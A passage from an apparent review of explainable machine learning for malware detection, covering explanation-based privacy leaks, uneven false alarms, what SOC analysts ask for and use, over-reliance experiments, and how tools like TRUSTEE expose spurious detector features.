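Vendors also have a commercial reason for secrecy. M13, a manager in Mink and colleagues' study, worried that explanations would leak intellectual property to customers. M13 wanted to be able to redact parts of an explanation, show customers conceptually how a decision worked without revealing source code, and offer "differentiated levels of access" based on how much the vendor trusted each customer.

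One full explanation from the invented detector reveals enough for a customer to reconstruct the entire model. The flagged app has all five features, so its full relevance list contains all five weights. The prediction confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a score of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The relevances add up to 2.6, so the missing bias must be 1.1 − 2.6 = −1.5.

Real detectors are much larger, and a Drebin-style display of the top few features reveals only a handful of weights at a time. Neural networks have no fixed weight for each feature that a customer could copy. Repeated explanations can still help someone build an imitation of the detector, an attack called model extraction. M13's redaction would slow this attack, but it would also make explanations less useful to some honest customers. A tier-1 analyst may need only the conceptual version, while a reverse engineer at the same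 company may need the exact evidence. A vendor that sets one access level per customer will therefore show too little to one or too much to the other.

Explanations can also reveal which data a model was trained on. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Li and Gadyatskaya report that Kuppa and Le-Khac validated explanation-based membership inference and model extraction attacks on leaked passwords and network traffic. Membership in a dataset of public malware samples reveals little about anyone, but it reveals more if the training set includes a customer's confidential documents or unreleased software.

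Such leaks give the model maintainer a reason to use explanations, as long as the maintainer sees them first. *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024) explains the decisions of a spam filter trained on emails from the US company Enron. Some of the most important words in spam made sense, such as "money" and "million", but those in legitimate emails included "enron", "houston" and "bob", an employee's name. These words are a security risk because spammers could use them to get past the filter. They are also a privacy problem, because under the GDPR a person can ask an organisation to erase their data, and deleting an email from the training set does not remove what the model learned from it. Warnecke developed a way to remove features and labels by updating the model's parameters directly, without retraining it from scratch.

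That example involves spam, but maintainers also train malware detectors on emails and documents, so privacy awareness is a reasonable goal for them. It is of little use to a triager who is trying to close one alert.

### Honest developers and uneven false alarms

An honest developer whose program triggers a false alarm is in a similar position to a borrower wrongly refused a loan. The developer can lose users and income, had no part in choosing the detector, and usually cannot see why it flagged the program. Developers also lack a customer's power to complain. Mink and colleagues' interviews suggest that customers leave a vendor over false alarms, but only over those they notice and care about. Blocking a small developer's program may bother very few of them.

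Detectors can treat some kinds of benign software much worse than others without this showing in the usual measurements. Take a detector with the usual false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose that 95% of benign files come from large publishers and 5% from small developers, and that the false-alarm rates for the two groups are 0.5% and 10.5%. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1.0%.

In a million benign files, the detector would wrongly flag 4,750 of the 950,000 from large publishers and 5,250 of the 50,000 from small developers. These figures are invented, but they show that a detector can meet the benchmark's standard while flagging about one in ten benign programs from a particular group.

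Malware detectors are likely to treat harmless software somewhat unevenly. Shokouhinejad and colleagues explain that benign files are much harder to collect than malicious ones, so researchers commonly take them from the operating system on their own machines. They cite studies in which models learned to separate files purely by whether they belonged to the operating system. A detector trained that way has seen few examples of harmless software from independent developers. The survey also lists identifying biases as a benefit of explainability, which seems inconsistent with its low ranking of fairness.

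False-alarm rates can also vary with what a program is for. In the invented detector, a legitimate messaging app that sends texts, reads phone details, contacts its own server and has an icon scores −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the detector flags it. A harmless torch app with adverts, a server address and an icon scores −0.8 and passes. Drebin's real false alarms followed a similar pattern. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because harmful and harmless messaging apps need the same permissions. An explanation can at least show the maintainer that the errors have a common cause, which can't be seen from the overall false-alarm rate.

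Outside researchers would struggle to measure how often detectors wrongly flag small developers' software. SOREL-20M and BODMAS, two of the datasets that Shokouhinejad and colleagues list, withhold their benign files, although SOREL-20M offers almost ten million malicious Windows programs for download. Shokouhinejad and colleagues note that restricting access avoids legal and copyright problems. It also prevents outsiders from sorting the benign files by developer or purpose and comparing error rates. The frequency of these errors therefore remains an open question, and the low ranking of fairness cannot rest on evidence that the problem is small.

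Giving every developer a full explanation would be unsafe, because a vendor cannot easily tell an honest developer from a malware author who claims to be one. A better arrangement could follow the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR, even where the article does not apply. They separate the right to contest a decision and have a person review it from the right to learn how the model works. A developer can submit the program for review, and the vendor's analyst can examine the relevance list and the program's behaviour in private. The developer then receives a corrected verdict or a general reason, such as the type of harm alleged, but not a list of changes that would get the program past the detector.

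### Employees and the contents of their files

The assumption that a detector judges only files holds less often as security tools collect more kinds of data. R10, a researcher in Mink and colleagues' study, described systems that recognise an account's real owner from how often they click, how they touch the screen and which pages they visit. Such a system can detect an attacker who has stolen a password, but it has to profile the employee to do so, and an explanation of its alert will describe that employee's behaviour.

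A security product that scores employees' behaviour is closely comparable to a lending system. It can make more mistakes about some people than others, such as people with disabilities that affect how they type or employees who work unusual hours. Annex III of the AI Act includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so such a product may fall under rules that do not apply to an ordinary malware detector. An employee who faces discipline because of an alert also has a much stronger claim to reasons than the author of a flagged file, although the employer may have to delay giving them during an investigation.

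Privacy can matter even when the verdict concerns only a file. An infected document may be a CV or a medical letter. A sandbox recording can include file paths with a user's name, and the computer memory analysed by systems such as EGAMA-RC may contain messages and passwords. Under the GDPR, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as the processing is necessary and proportionate. An explanation that quotes the suspicious part of a document can expose that text to dozens of people who read the ticket, or to an outside vendor. Showing the type of evidence first, and the text only on request, would expose less but add a step for the analyst.

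Little evidence exists on how much practitioners care about privacy. It came up as a concern about explanations in Mink and colleagues' interviews, but M13's example was about trade secrets, not people. The researchers did not recruit anyone from the European Economic Area or mainland China because privacy laws there complicated the requirements for consent and data handling. Their sample therefore excludes practitioners who work under some of the strictest privacy rules, and may understate how much privacy matters.

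The survey's ranking is sound for an in-house analyst investigating an ordinary program file. That analyst mainly needs to know whether to believe the verdict and what to do next, and group comparisons or checks for memorised data would only slow the decision. The ranking does not suit maintainers, who choose the training data and the threshold and so determine whose software the detector wrongly blocks. It also does not suit app stores, which can take away a developer's livelihood, or tools that score employees and read their documents. Fairness and privacy should be among the primary goals in these cases.

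## What do analysts ask for, and what do they use?

Shokouhinejad and colleagues ranked the goals of explanation without asking any analysts. Other researchers have asked analysts what they want, and a few have recorded what analysts do once an explanation is available. In interviews, practitioners welcomed almost every kind of explanation, but during live work one team seldom opened the explanations it had.

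### Four kinds of explanation, two purposes

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, only two of whom had the job title of security analyst. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester. All had at least a year's experience with tools that separate attacks from harmless activity. The interviewers adapted four example explanations to tasks each person knew and asked whether the explanations would help.

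| Explanation | Had met it in a tool | Thought it would help | Would use it to check the model | Would use it to understand the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 3 | 15 | 7 | 5 (with history) |
| The object's own history | 4 | 16 | 2 | 5 (with features) |
| Similar examples | 3 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Prediction confidence | 7 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

Only three participants had encountered highlighted features in a real tool, so at least 12 of the 15 who liked them were imagining how the features would work. Two participants thought that none of the four explanations would meet their needs.

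Ten participants wanted to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the security event. Prediction confidence helped only with checking the model, since a figure of 90% gives no information about what a file does. M13, a manager, would have used it to set a policy, such as investigating by hand whenever confidence was below 70%. R10, a researcher, thought a figure like 72% would make security people nervous, because they want a verdict to be either right or wrong.

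Highlighted features can help people check the model and investigate the attack, but the two tasks involve different questions. In the invented Android app, the permission to send text messages is first in the list of highlighted features. Someone checking the model asks whether that permission is a sensible reason to suspect this app. Someone investigating the attack asks which numbers the app texts and what the messages cost, which the list does not show.

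Participants liked similar examples because they could reuse what they already knew about an earlier case. M17, another manager, wanted examples from roughly the last 90 to 120 days, because attackers in a current campaign tend to repeat themselves. D07, a developer, had found that the closest matches worldwide confused people and that examples from a customer's own network were more practical. If the detector flagged a network packet today but had let an identical one through two weeks ago, E04, an engineer, would investigate whether the model had changed and whether the earlier packet was an attack that nobody noticed.

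The participants worried mainly that explanations would create work. M12 did not know anyone who reacted to an alert without investigating it first. An explanation therefore saves time only if it shortens that investigation. D08, a developer, warned against overloading analysts with information. E06, an engineer, feared that a wrong explanation would lead someone to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. A02, one of the two analysts, suggested warning readers that the machine can be wrong and showing them the conflicting signals behind its reasoning.

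Participants also wanted information that no feature attribution contains. M17 compared machine learning to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. M17 wanted to know which addresses and ports to block so that an intruder couldn't move between machines, who the attacker was, and why they had chosen this target. E04 wanted to see how experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. This information has to come from network logs, threat intelligence and old tickets.

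Recommending actions carries risk. M17 thought general explanations were fairly safe but specific instructions were riskier, because they can make things worse if they are wrong. M15, also a manager, doubted that analysts needed recommended actions at all. M15's team already had playbooks, which its leadership reviewed regularly, and a tool's advice could conflict with them.

In interviews, participants mostly agreed with the many researchers who expect rules to be easier to interpret than machine learning. However, one participant, M17, described analysts who could not understand an alert from a rule and had to find the person who wrote it. Although a short rule may be readable, a large collection of other people's rules can be as hard to interpret as a model.

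Mink and colleagues do not generalise from their sample, and they acknowledge that participants may have given socially desirable answers. Their interviews are better evidence of the range of needs than of how common each need is. They are especially weak evidence about triage because the sample included so many managers and so few analysts.

### Differences between the tiers

Rastogi and colleagues reached more of the people who handle alerts, surveying 248 SOC staff and interviewing 24 over three months. Nine of the interviewees worked in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3. They recruited through professional forums and asked participants to pass the invitation on, which favours people with good professional networks. They showed survey participants pictures of two mock dashboards and asked which explanations seemed actionable or trustworthy. The paper reports almost none of the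 survey's figures, so the differences it describes between tiers come from the interviews, only four of which were with tier 3 staff.

Tier-1 analysts wanted a short summary, a recommended next step and any matching indicators of compromise (traces such as a known malicious address or file). Tier-2 analysts wanted a causal account that connected the alert with others. One interviewee said that several serious alerts may be separate incidents or stages of a single attack, and that analysts have to find the connection themselves. Tier-3 analysts wanted details of the model's internals, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time.

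Needs also varied with experience. Several people with more than three years in the job had little use for basic descriptions of attacks or step-by-step advice, but thought newcomers would benefit from them. Senior staff who wrote reports wanted a record of which model had produced an explanation, when, and with what settings. Unlike triagers with long queues, they needed to be able to defend a decision months later.

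Interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores during live triage. One tier-2 analyst would look first at the key analysis and the immediate actions. Another wanted to know how a percentage was reached, for instance which logs or past incidents supported it. Interviewees trusted an explanation more when it referred to their own organisation, for example with a note that a user had never opened a certain resource at that hour.

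Rastogi and colleagues summarise their interviews in a "Trust–Explainability curve", in which trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much. To draw it, they coded interview statements by the complexity of the explanation and the trust the speaker expressed, then averaged the results. In the 20 ratings they publish, from ten analysts, average trust rises from 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, with no fall at high complexity. The complexity labels are also doubtful. The two statements with the highest trust rating, 9, are labelled high complexity, but both praise immediate action steps, which are hardly complex.

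The published ratings therefore do not support the falling half of the curve. Interviewees did complain about long explanations, but their complaints concerned time at least as much as trust. These complaints are a good reason to show a short explanation first and provide the rest on request, but they do not establish an ideal amount of detail for each tier.

### An explainer in live work

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, went beyond interviews and recorded what analysts did. They worked with a team of 11 at one large organisation, where a classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. They added explanations from TreeSHAP, a feature attribution method for models built from decision trees. TreeSHAP gives each feature a share of the prediction, calculated as the average change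 the feature makes when added to different combinations of the others.

Analysts saw the ten most influential features in a bar chart, with red bars for malicious and green for benign. The researchers added code that recorded clicks and mouse movements without interrupting anyone. They collected data for 36 days before the new tool arrived, when an older, less organised explanation was available, and for 43 days afterwards.

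The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts over the two periods, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation for 2 of 9 events and the new one for 2 of 8. The researchers had expected a new tool to attract more interest, and they concluded that explanations were not part of these analysts' daily work.

Some of the reasons for not using the tool were practical. The model's verdict appeared in the main incident-tracking system, but the explanation was in a menu in another program. Some people who missed the team's day of training said that was why they did not use the tool. Feature names such as "pdf_text_keyword_view" also meant little to anyone who did not know the model.

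A more basic reason was that the analysts were not trying to find out why a detector had reached its verdict. Other tools had already dealt with the easy malware, so the files that reached the team were hard cases on which detectors often disagreed. Studying one detector's verdict was not necessarily the quickest way to decide whether a file was malware. Analysts could look at the file itself, or at data displays that developers had designed with analysts' feedback. They also seemed to trust the classifier enough to use its output without checking its reasoning.

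### Why the study cannot show an effect on accuracy

The paper's abstract states that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but the data cannot show whether they did. The researchers recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, which they did in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict. Agreement does not establish accuracy, because the analyst and the classifier can make the same mistake. Analysts also opened the new explanation for only two events, and the classifier's verdict was "uncertain" in one of them, which leaves one event where agreement could be measured.

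The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, which would include any missed malware. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, either. If analysts open an explanation mainly when a file is difficult, a simple comparison will make explanations look harmful even if they help.

Testing whether explanations improve decisions would require a much larger study. If explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 80% to 90%, researchers would need about 200 events with explanations and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. This team promoted eight events in 43 days. At that rate, collecting 200 would take nearly three years, even if analysts opened every explanation.

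The other comparisons are no stronger. Events for which analysts opened an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes in the first period and 724 in the second, but the second average comes from only two events, one of which lasted about a day. The opening rates are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3% to 60% for the old explanation and 3% to 65% for the new one. The study is good evidence that this team did not use explanations routinely, but it cannot show whether the new tool made them slightly more or less popular.

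The researchers also sent the 11 analysts a 16-item questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, and one completed it. People who agree to an hour's interview about explanations may well be more interested in them than colleagues who are too busy to answer a short survey.

### The maintainers wanted more from the same tool

After this disappointing result, Nyre-Yu and colleagues looked for people whose work involves questioning the model, and interviewed three at the same organisation. One was the main maintainer, who built, tested and retrained the classifier. The other two helped monitor it and supported the analysts.

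The maintainers looked for wrong predictions and borderline files, determined whether each file was malicious, and decided whether adding it to the training data would improve the model. The reasons behind a prediction matter throughout this work because they can show that the classifier lacks a useful feature or relies on a bad one.

All three said the model's output was hard to judge because the tool gave no confidence figure. They also objected to seeing only the top ten features. They wanted the total weight on each side and the net result, so they could see how close a file was to the boundary. A list of only the largest weights can make the case look stronger than it is, as with the invented Android app.

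The analysts also asked for clear definitions of features, the importance of each feature across the whole model, and a way to search for similar files. They also wanted to see which part of the PDF had triggered a feature. This would help because they had to leave the tool and search the original file for the evidence, and even a chart that is entirely faithful to the model may not spare them that search.

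The interviews showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict and the maintainer then uses that decision as a training label, the model could be trained to repeat its own mistake. An explanation might prevent this, but only if it prompts someone to examine the file.

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports similar reactions from cyber analysts and project stakeholders who were shown two attribution methods. The model in this study decided whether a Python file contained machine-learning code, not whether it was malware, and the tool highlighted the words behind each decision. One user gave the kind of feedback a maintainer needs, asking whether the model should be relying on "def" and "print", which are common in Python programs of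 every kind.

The same users found it a burden to inspect highlighted words file by file. The two methods sometimes contradicted each other, which confused people, and some analysts expected the explanations to retrain the model automatically. Suh and colleagues describe these as early impressions, without a formal evaluation. But the impressions fit the maintainers' interviews, in that attributions can help people find faults in a model even when they are too slow for daily triage.

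### When a good explanation supports a wrong verdict

Even when analysts use an explanation, it can fail by convincing them to accept a wrong verdict. Rastogi and colleagues report, as a point in favour of explanations, that participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. But this willingness may be a sign of over-reliance, which means trusting a system more than its reliability justifies.

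The finding is based on what people said they would accept, and nobody measured how they behaved when the system was wrong. One interviewee reasoned that information with 60% accuracy would still save time about 60% of the time, and expected to learn from experience when to distrust it. That is sensible if analysts can recognise the other 40%, but if they can't, a relevant explanation with supporting evidence makes the errors harder to notice.

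How easily an analyst can check an explanation therefore matters a great deal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier experiments from outside security and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the invented app, looking up the server address is quick, but deciding whether the app has a good reason to send texts takes longer, so a busy triager may accept the suggestion without checking it.

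The best experimental evidence from security operations concerns phishing emails. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product on 167 professional analysts, who each judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 could see the AI's verdict and a brief written reason, and 59 received the emails in an order based on the AI's verdicts but weren't told about the AI.

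The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. To the malicious email, he attached the reason given for clearing a genuine email of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the reason for clearing a real Microsoft 365 message.

| The AI's verdict | What was measured | Without AI | With verdict and reason |
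|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analyst agreed | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, wrong | Analyst was misled or erred | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, correct | Analyst agreed | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrong | Analyst missed the attack | 17% | 46% |

When the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who could see its output missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. The differences for malicious verdicts were small and not statistically significant. A likely reason is that analysts investigate after a malicious verdict but, when busy, may stop after an all-clear.

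This deference also helped, because most of the AI's all-clears were correct. Each queue had 19 correctly cleared emails, and the AI group wrongly flagged about four fewer harmless emails per analyst but missed about 0.3 more malicious ones. Deferring to the AI was therefore worthwhile only if one missed attack did less harm than about 14 false alarms. Many security teams would consider a missed attack far more harmful than that.

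Bono told participants that the AI's all-clears were about 95% correct, which was true of the queue, but knowing the average did not help them find the exception. Any explanation that aims only to produce the right overall level of trust has this problem, because an analyst has to decide about one particular file.

The experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the written reasons, because no group received the verdict alone. Analysts saw the verdict on the main screen, but the reason was in a separate text file that they could ignore. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the harm. The control group saw its emails in random order, while the AI group saw the emails that the AI considered malicious first and the false all-clear later. Bono also works for the company that makes the product.

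Because analysts mostly defer to the AI when it clears an email, Bono proposes no longer showing them the cleared emails. With this change, analysts caught 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute on the original emails. About 83% of the improvement came from removing cleared emails from the queue, and 17% from showing the AI's verdicts and reasons. However, analysts then have no chance to catch a malicious email that the AI has wrongly cleared.

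Malware detectors work similarly when they pass low-scoring files without human review, but analysts sometimes see benign verdicts. In the PDF and macro study, the classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 promoted events benign. Bono's results suggest that explaining why a file looks harmless requires more caution than explaining why it looks dangerous.

### Other experiments on explanations and deference

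*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* compares explanation styles. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar and a written reason on request.

| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
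| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals led to better decisions but took more time and effort. The difference in accuracy between counterfactuals and the hybrid was not statistically significant. No one judged alerts without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that any of the four styles is better than a bare verdict. Its "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire about trust, which does not measure whether people trusted the system at the right moments.

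Rastogi and colleagues report a simulated trial of CORTEX, their proposed design for adjusting explanations to the analyst's tier. Average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert, and trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. The paper does not give the number of participants, so these figures are weak evidence. Matching the model's confidence is also a poor test of trust if the model is confidently wrong.

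Findings from other fields differ on how common over-reliance is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies of explanations that found automation bias (a tendency to follow automated advice too readily) and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic work. This makes Bono's result striking, because his participants were professionals who judged real emails and earned more for accurate answers.

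Effort is one of the causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. A security tool would probably encourage the same behaviour if it let analysts close an alert with one click but required a written justification for disagreeing with the model.

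*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about language models. Over-reliance was a central concern. False alarms have long been the main complaint in SOC work, but these practitioners worried that delegating more to AI would lead to missed attacks. The interviewers had listed over-reliance among five risks to discuss, which may have made it more prominent. Most participants still rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

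To reduce over-reliance, a team can have analysts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this helps. In triage, however, it would take up much of the time the tool was meant to save. A team could require it only for a sample of alerts, or for verdicts that would close a case involving an important machine.

None of these experiments tested feature attributions from a malware detector on working analysts. Researchers often postpone such tests. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a triage experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and ethics-approval constraints. *PROVEX* (2025) presents an explanation tool designed to increase analysts' trust but also leaves its user study to future work. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies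 of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or field use.

### Weighing wishes against use

The interviews and the usage logs conflict less than they first appear to. Practitioners approved of explanations provided they added context, supported a next step and did not create extra work. The TreeSHAP tool met none of these conditions for the analysts, who had to open another program to read a chart of unfamiliar feature names. Their behaviour in the logs is consistent with what people in both interview studies said about triage. It mainly undermines the assumption that, because 15 out of 18 interviewees liked highlighted features, analysts will use them.

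Analysts use AI output that suits their routine. In the university SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, they reused an AI assistant's output in the closing reports for more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it. The assistant presented its evidence in the same form as a manual investigation, with screenshots of the pages it had looked up. The researchers concluded that ease of checking affected adoption most. However, analysts chose when to use the assistant, and the researchers were on hand to help. The reuse rate also does not show whether the assistant's conclusions were correct.

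Usage logs are better evidence than interviews of whether analysts will open a particular display, but interviews are better for finding decisions that current tools do not support. Neither can show whether an explanation leads to better decisions. That requires an experiment in which some of the detector's verdicts are wrong and one group of analysts sees no explanations.

This evidence suggests that explanations for triage should aim mainly for informativeness rather than trustworthiness. Triagers seldom have time to examine the model, and the analysts in the live study did not see doing so as their job. Maintainers do examine the model, so trustworthiness matters more in their work. Both groups like confidence figures, but an analyst cannot learn what the malware does from a number alone.

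The table below combines what analysts say they need with what they were observed to use. The three main studies did not cover reverse engineers as a group, so the row for reverse engineers is inferred from the work they do.

| Role | Decision | What the explanation should provide | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier-1 triager | Close or escalate the alert | A short reason that is quick to check, matches with known threats, and a next step | Nine interviews by Rastogi and colleagues; low use of feature charts in Nyre-Yu and colleagues |
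| Tier-2 incident responder | How far the attack has spread and what to block or isolate | A timeline that connects alerts, affected machines and addresses | Eleven interviews by Rastogi and colleagues; similar requests in Mink and colleagues |
| Tier-3 threat hunter | Where else to search and which detection rules to change | Model details, uncertainty and changes over time | Four interviews by Rastogi and colleagues |
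| Reverse engineer | What the file does and which parts to examine first | The code or content behind each important feature | Inference from their tasks |
| Model maintainer | Whether a verdict is wrong and whether to retrain on the file | Prediction confidence, totals for each side, feature definitions, global importance and similar files | Three interviews by Nyre-Yu and colleagues |

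## Can an explanation show whether a detector deserves trust?

An explanation can show that a detector does not deserve trust, but it cannot prove that it does. A maintainer who finds that a detector relies heavily on a feature unrelated to malicious behaviour has reason enough to doubt how it will perform after deployment. Finding no such feature is much weaker evidence for trusting the detector, because the explanation may have missed one.

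### High scores for the wrong reasons

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four security systems that use neural networks and examined which features drove their decisions. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one looks for vulnerabilities in source code. Their accuracy on test data ranged from 91% to 99%, but Warnecke and colleagues report that all four relied strongly on artifacts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but are unrelated to security.

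The PDF detector was the most accurate, at 99.4%. To explain its verdicts, the researchers used integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that gradually changes the input from a blank baseline to the file and adds up each feature's effect on the score along the way. They also counted how often the top features occurred in benign and malicious files. The last column below, calculated from their percentages, gives the accuracy of a detector that uses only that feature when half the files are malicious, as in this dataset.

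| The PDF contains | Benign files | Malicious files | Accuracy of this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 98.4% | 20.8% | 88.8% |
| JavaScript | 6.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| A trailer (a list of where the file's main parts are) | 89.3% | 97.7% | 54.2% |

JavaScript is a sensible reason to suspect a PDF, because attackers often use it to run malicious code, but fonts are not, since a PDF needs them to display text. Yet the two features are almost equally accurate on this dataset. An analyst can't use a test score to determine which feature is a sensible reason for suspicion, because the test files come from the same collection as the training files and share its peculiarities.

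The difference appears after deployment. An attacker can add a page of ordinary text to a malicious PDF so that it contains fonts and looks more like a benign file. Some harmless files, such as image-only scans of letters, also lack fonts. If such scans made up 30% of an organisation's harmless PDFs, a detector that relied only on fonts would wrongly flag all of them, giving a false-positive rate of 30%, compared with 1.6% in the dataset. The real detector uses 135 features, so the effect would be smaller, but the maintainer could not have predicted it from the 99.4%.

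A sensible feature can also be fragile. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker might evade the PDF detector by avoiding JavaScript or disguising it.

A detector can rely on good evidence for some verdicts and poor evidence for others. When one of the Android detectors classified apps as malicious, its top features included permissions to send text messages and read phone details, which fit known scams. When it classified apps as benign, the top features included a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet access, all of which are common in both classes. Warnecke and colleagues concede that signs of harmlessness are hard to interpret because harmless apps are varied.

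The system that searched source code for vulnerabilities gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equality signs. The detailed discussion of the second Android detector, however, describes only sensible features. For example, the detector relied on instructions from the function that intercepts texts and calls in every sample of the GoldDream malware family. The evidence of reliance on artifacts is therefore clearer for the other three systems than for this detector.

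Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, looked for artifacts in two Windows detectors that read a file's raw bytes. They measured how much relevance fell on slack bytes, the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections of a program. On benign files, slack bytes received 26% of the relevance in one detector and 41% in the other, while the program's code received about half. Slack bytes do not affect what a program does, so an attacker can fill them with whatever lowers the score. The sample had only 210 malicious and 210 benign files, and all the benign files came from one Windows 11 installation, so the figures may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its own programs.

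### How TRUSTEE imitates a detector

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, propose a tool called TRUSTEE that gives the maintainer one global explanation instead of many local ones. It fits a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the detector. TRUSTEE needs a dataset, preferably the one used for training, and the ability to ask the detector for verdicts. It then works as follows:

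1. The detector classifies every file in the dataset. The tree has to reproduce these verdicts, including the wrong ones.
2. TRUSTEE draws a random sample of the files, trains a tree on part of it and tests the tree on the rest.
3. Wherever the tree and the detector disagree, TRUSTEE adds the file to the dataset again with the detector's verdict, so that later trees get more practice on the difficult cases.
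4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, TRUSTEE keeps the tree with the highest fidelity to the detector's verdicts.
5. It prunes this tree to the few branches that handle the most files.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 several times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. This reduces the risk that the final tree reflects an unusual sample.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30% of the data, 50 trees per round, ten rounds and ten branches. Pruning makes the tree short enough to read but reduces its fidelity somewhat. In one of their examples, the full tree had 899 nodes (questions and final verdicts), too many for anyone to realistically check.

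A domain expert then has to judge whether the questions in the tree make sense. If a few features decide most cases, the detector may have found a shortcut, or the task may just be easy. The expert can remove the most important feature, retrain the detector and see whether its accuracy falls. Jacobs and colleagues treat unchanged accuracy as a strong sign that the data contains other spurious correlations. This inference is weaker for malware, because the retrained detector could also be relying on other genuine signs of malice.

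In one example, a neural network appeared to distinguish traffic on a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic almost perfectly. TRUSTEE reproduced all its test verdicts with a tree of three decisions, each based on one byte near the start of the recording. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same position held different information in the two classes. The tree revealed that the network had learned to recognise the format of the recordings rather than anything about VPN use.

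### Do static detectors mistake packing for malice?

Packing means compressing or encrypting a program and adding code that restores it when it runs. Software companies pack programs to make them smaller or protect them from copying, and malware authors do it to hide malicious code. If most of the packed files in a dataset are malware, a detector can score well by recognising packing.

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used TRUSTEE to test whether static Windows malware classifiers do this. Their main dataset had 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed benign files and 4,396 unpacked benign files, with 56,526 features. From it they built six training mixes of about 8,800 files, each half packed malware and half benign files. The packed share of the benign files rose from 0% to 100% across the six mixes, in steps of 20 percentage points. For each mix, they trained TabNet,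 a neural network, five times on different samples, applied TRUSTEE each time, and worked with security experts to examine the top features in the files themselves.

In the first mix, the classifier was largely separating unpacked files from packed ones. The top feature in four of the five runs was the text string "QQSV", which appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files but in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 packed malicious ones. Mohammed and Zhang traced the string to programs built with Microsoft's compiler, in which the bytes of four routine processor instructions happen to spell those letters. Packing scrambles the code, so the string usually disappears. Another important feature was entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, which rises when a program is compressed or encrypted.

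Once the benign files included packed programs, the classifier mostly switched to byte patterns from the digital certificates that developers use to sign software. In the third mix, where 40% of the benign files were packed, the leading certificate patterns appeared in about two-thirds of the packed benign files and at most 5% of the malware. Certificate patterns remained important when every file was packed, so balancing the data for packing removed one shortcut but left the classifier with another.

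The first mix provides the best evidence that a classifier can label a program malicious because it is packed, but that evidence is indirect. Mohammed and Zhang built that mix so that the packed programs were the malicious ones, and they do not report how the resulting classifier treated packed benign programs. A high false-alarm rate on those programs would have shown the error directly. The dataset also contains no unpacked malware, so every unpacked file in any mix was benign.

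Some direct evidence comes from commercial products. Static machine-learning products on VirusTotal had a high false-alarm rate on packed files, according to the creators' description of the dataset that Mohammed and Zhang used, which appears on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

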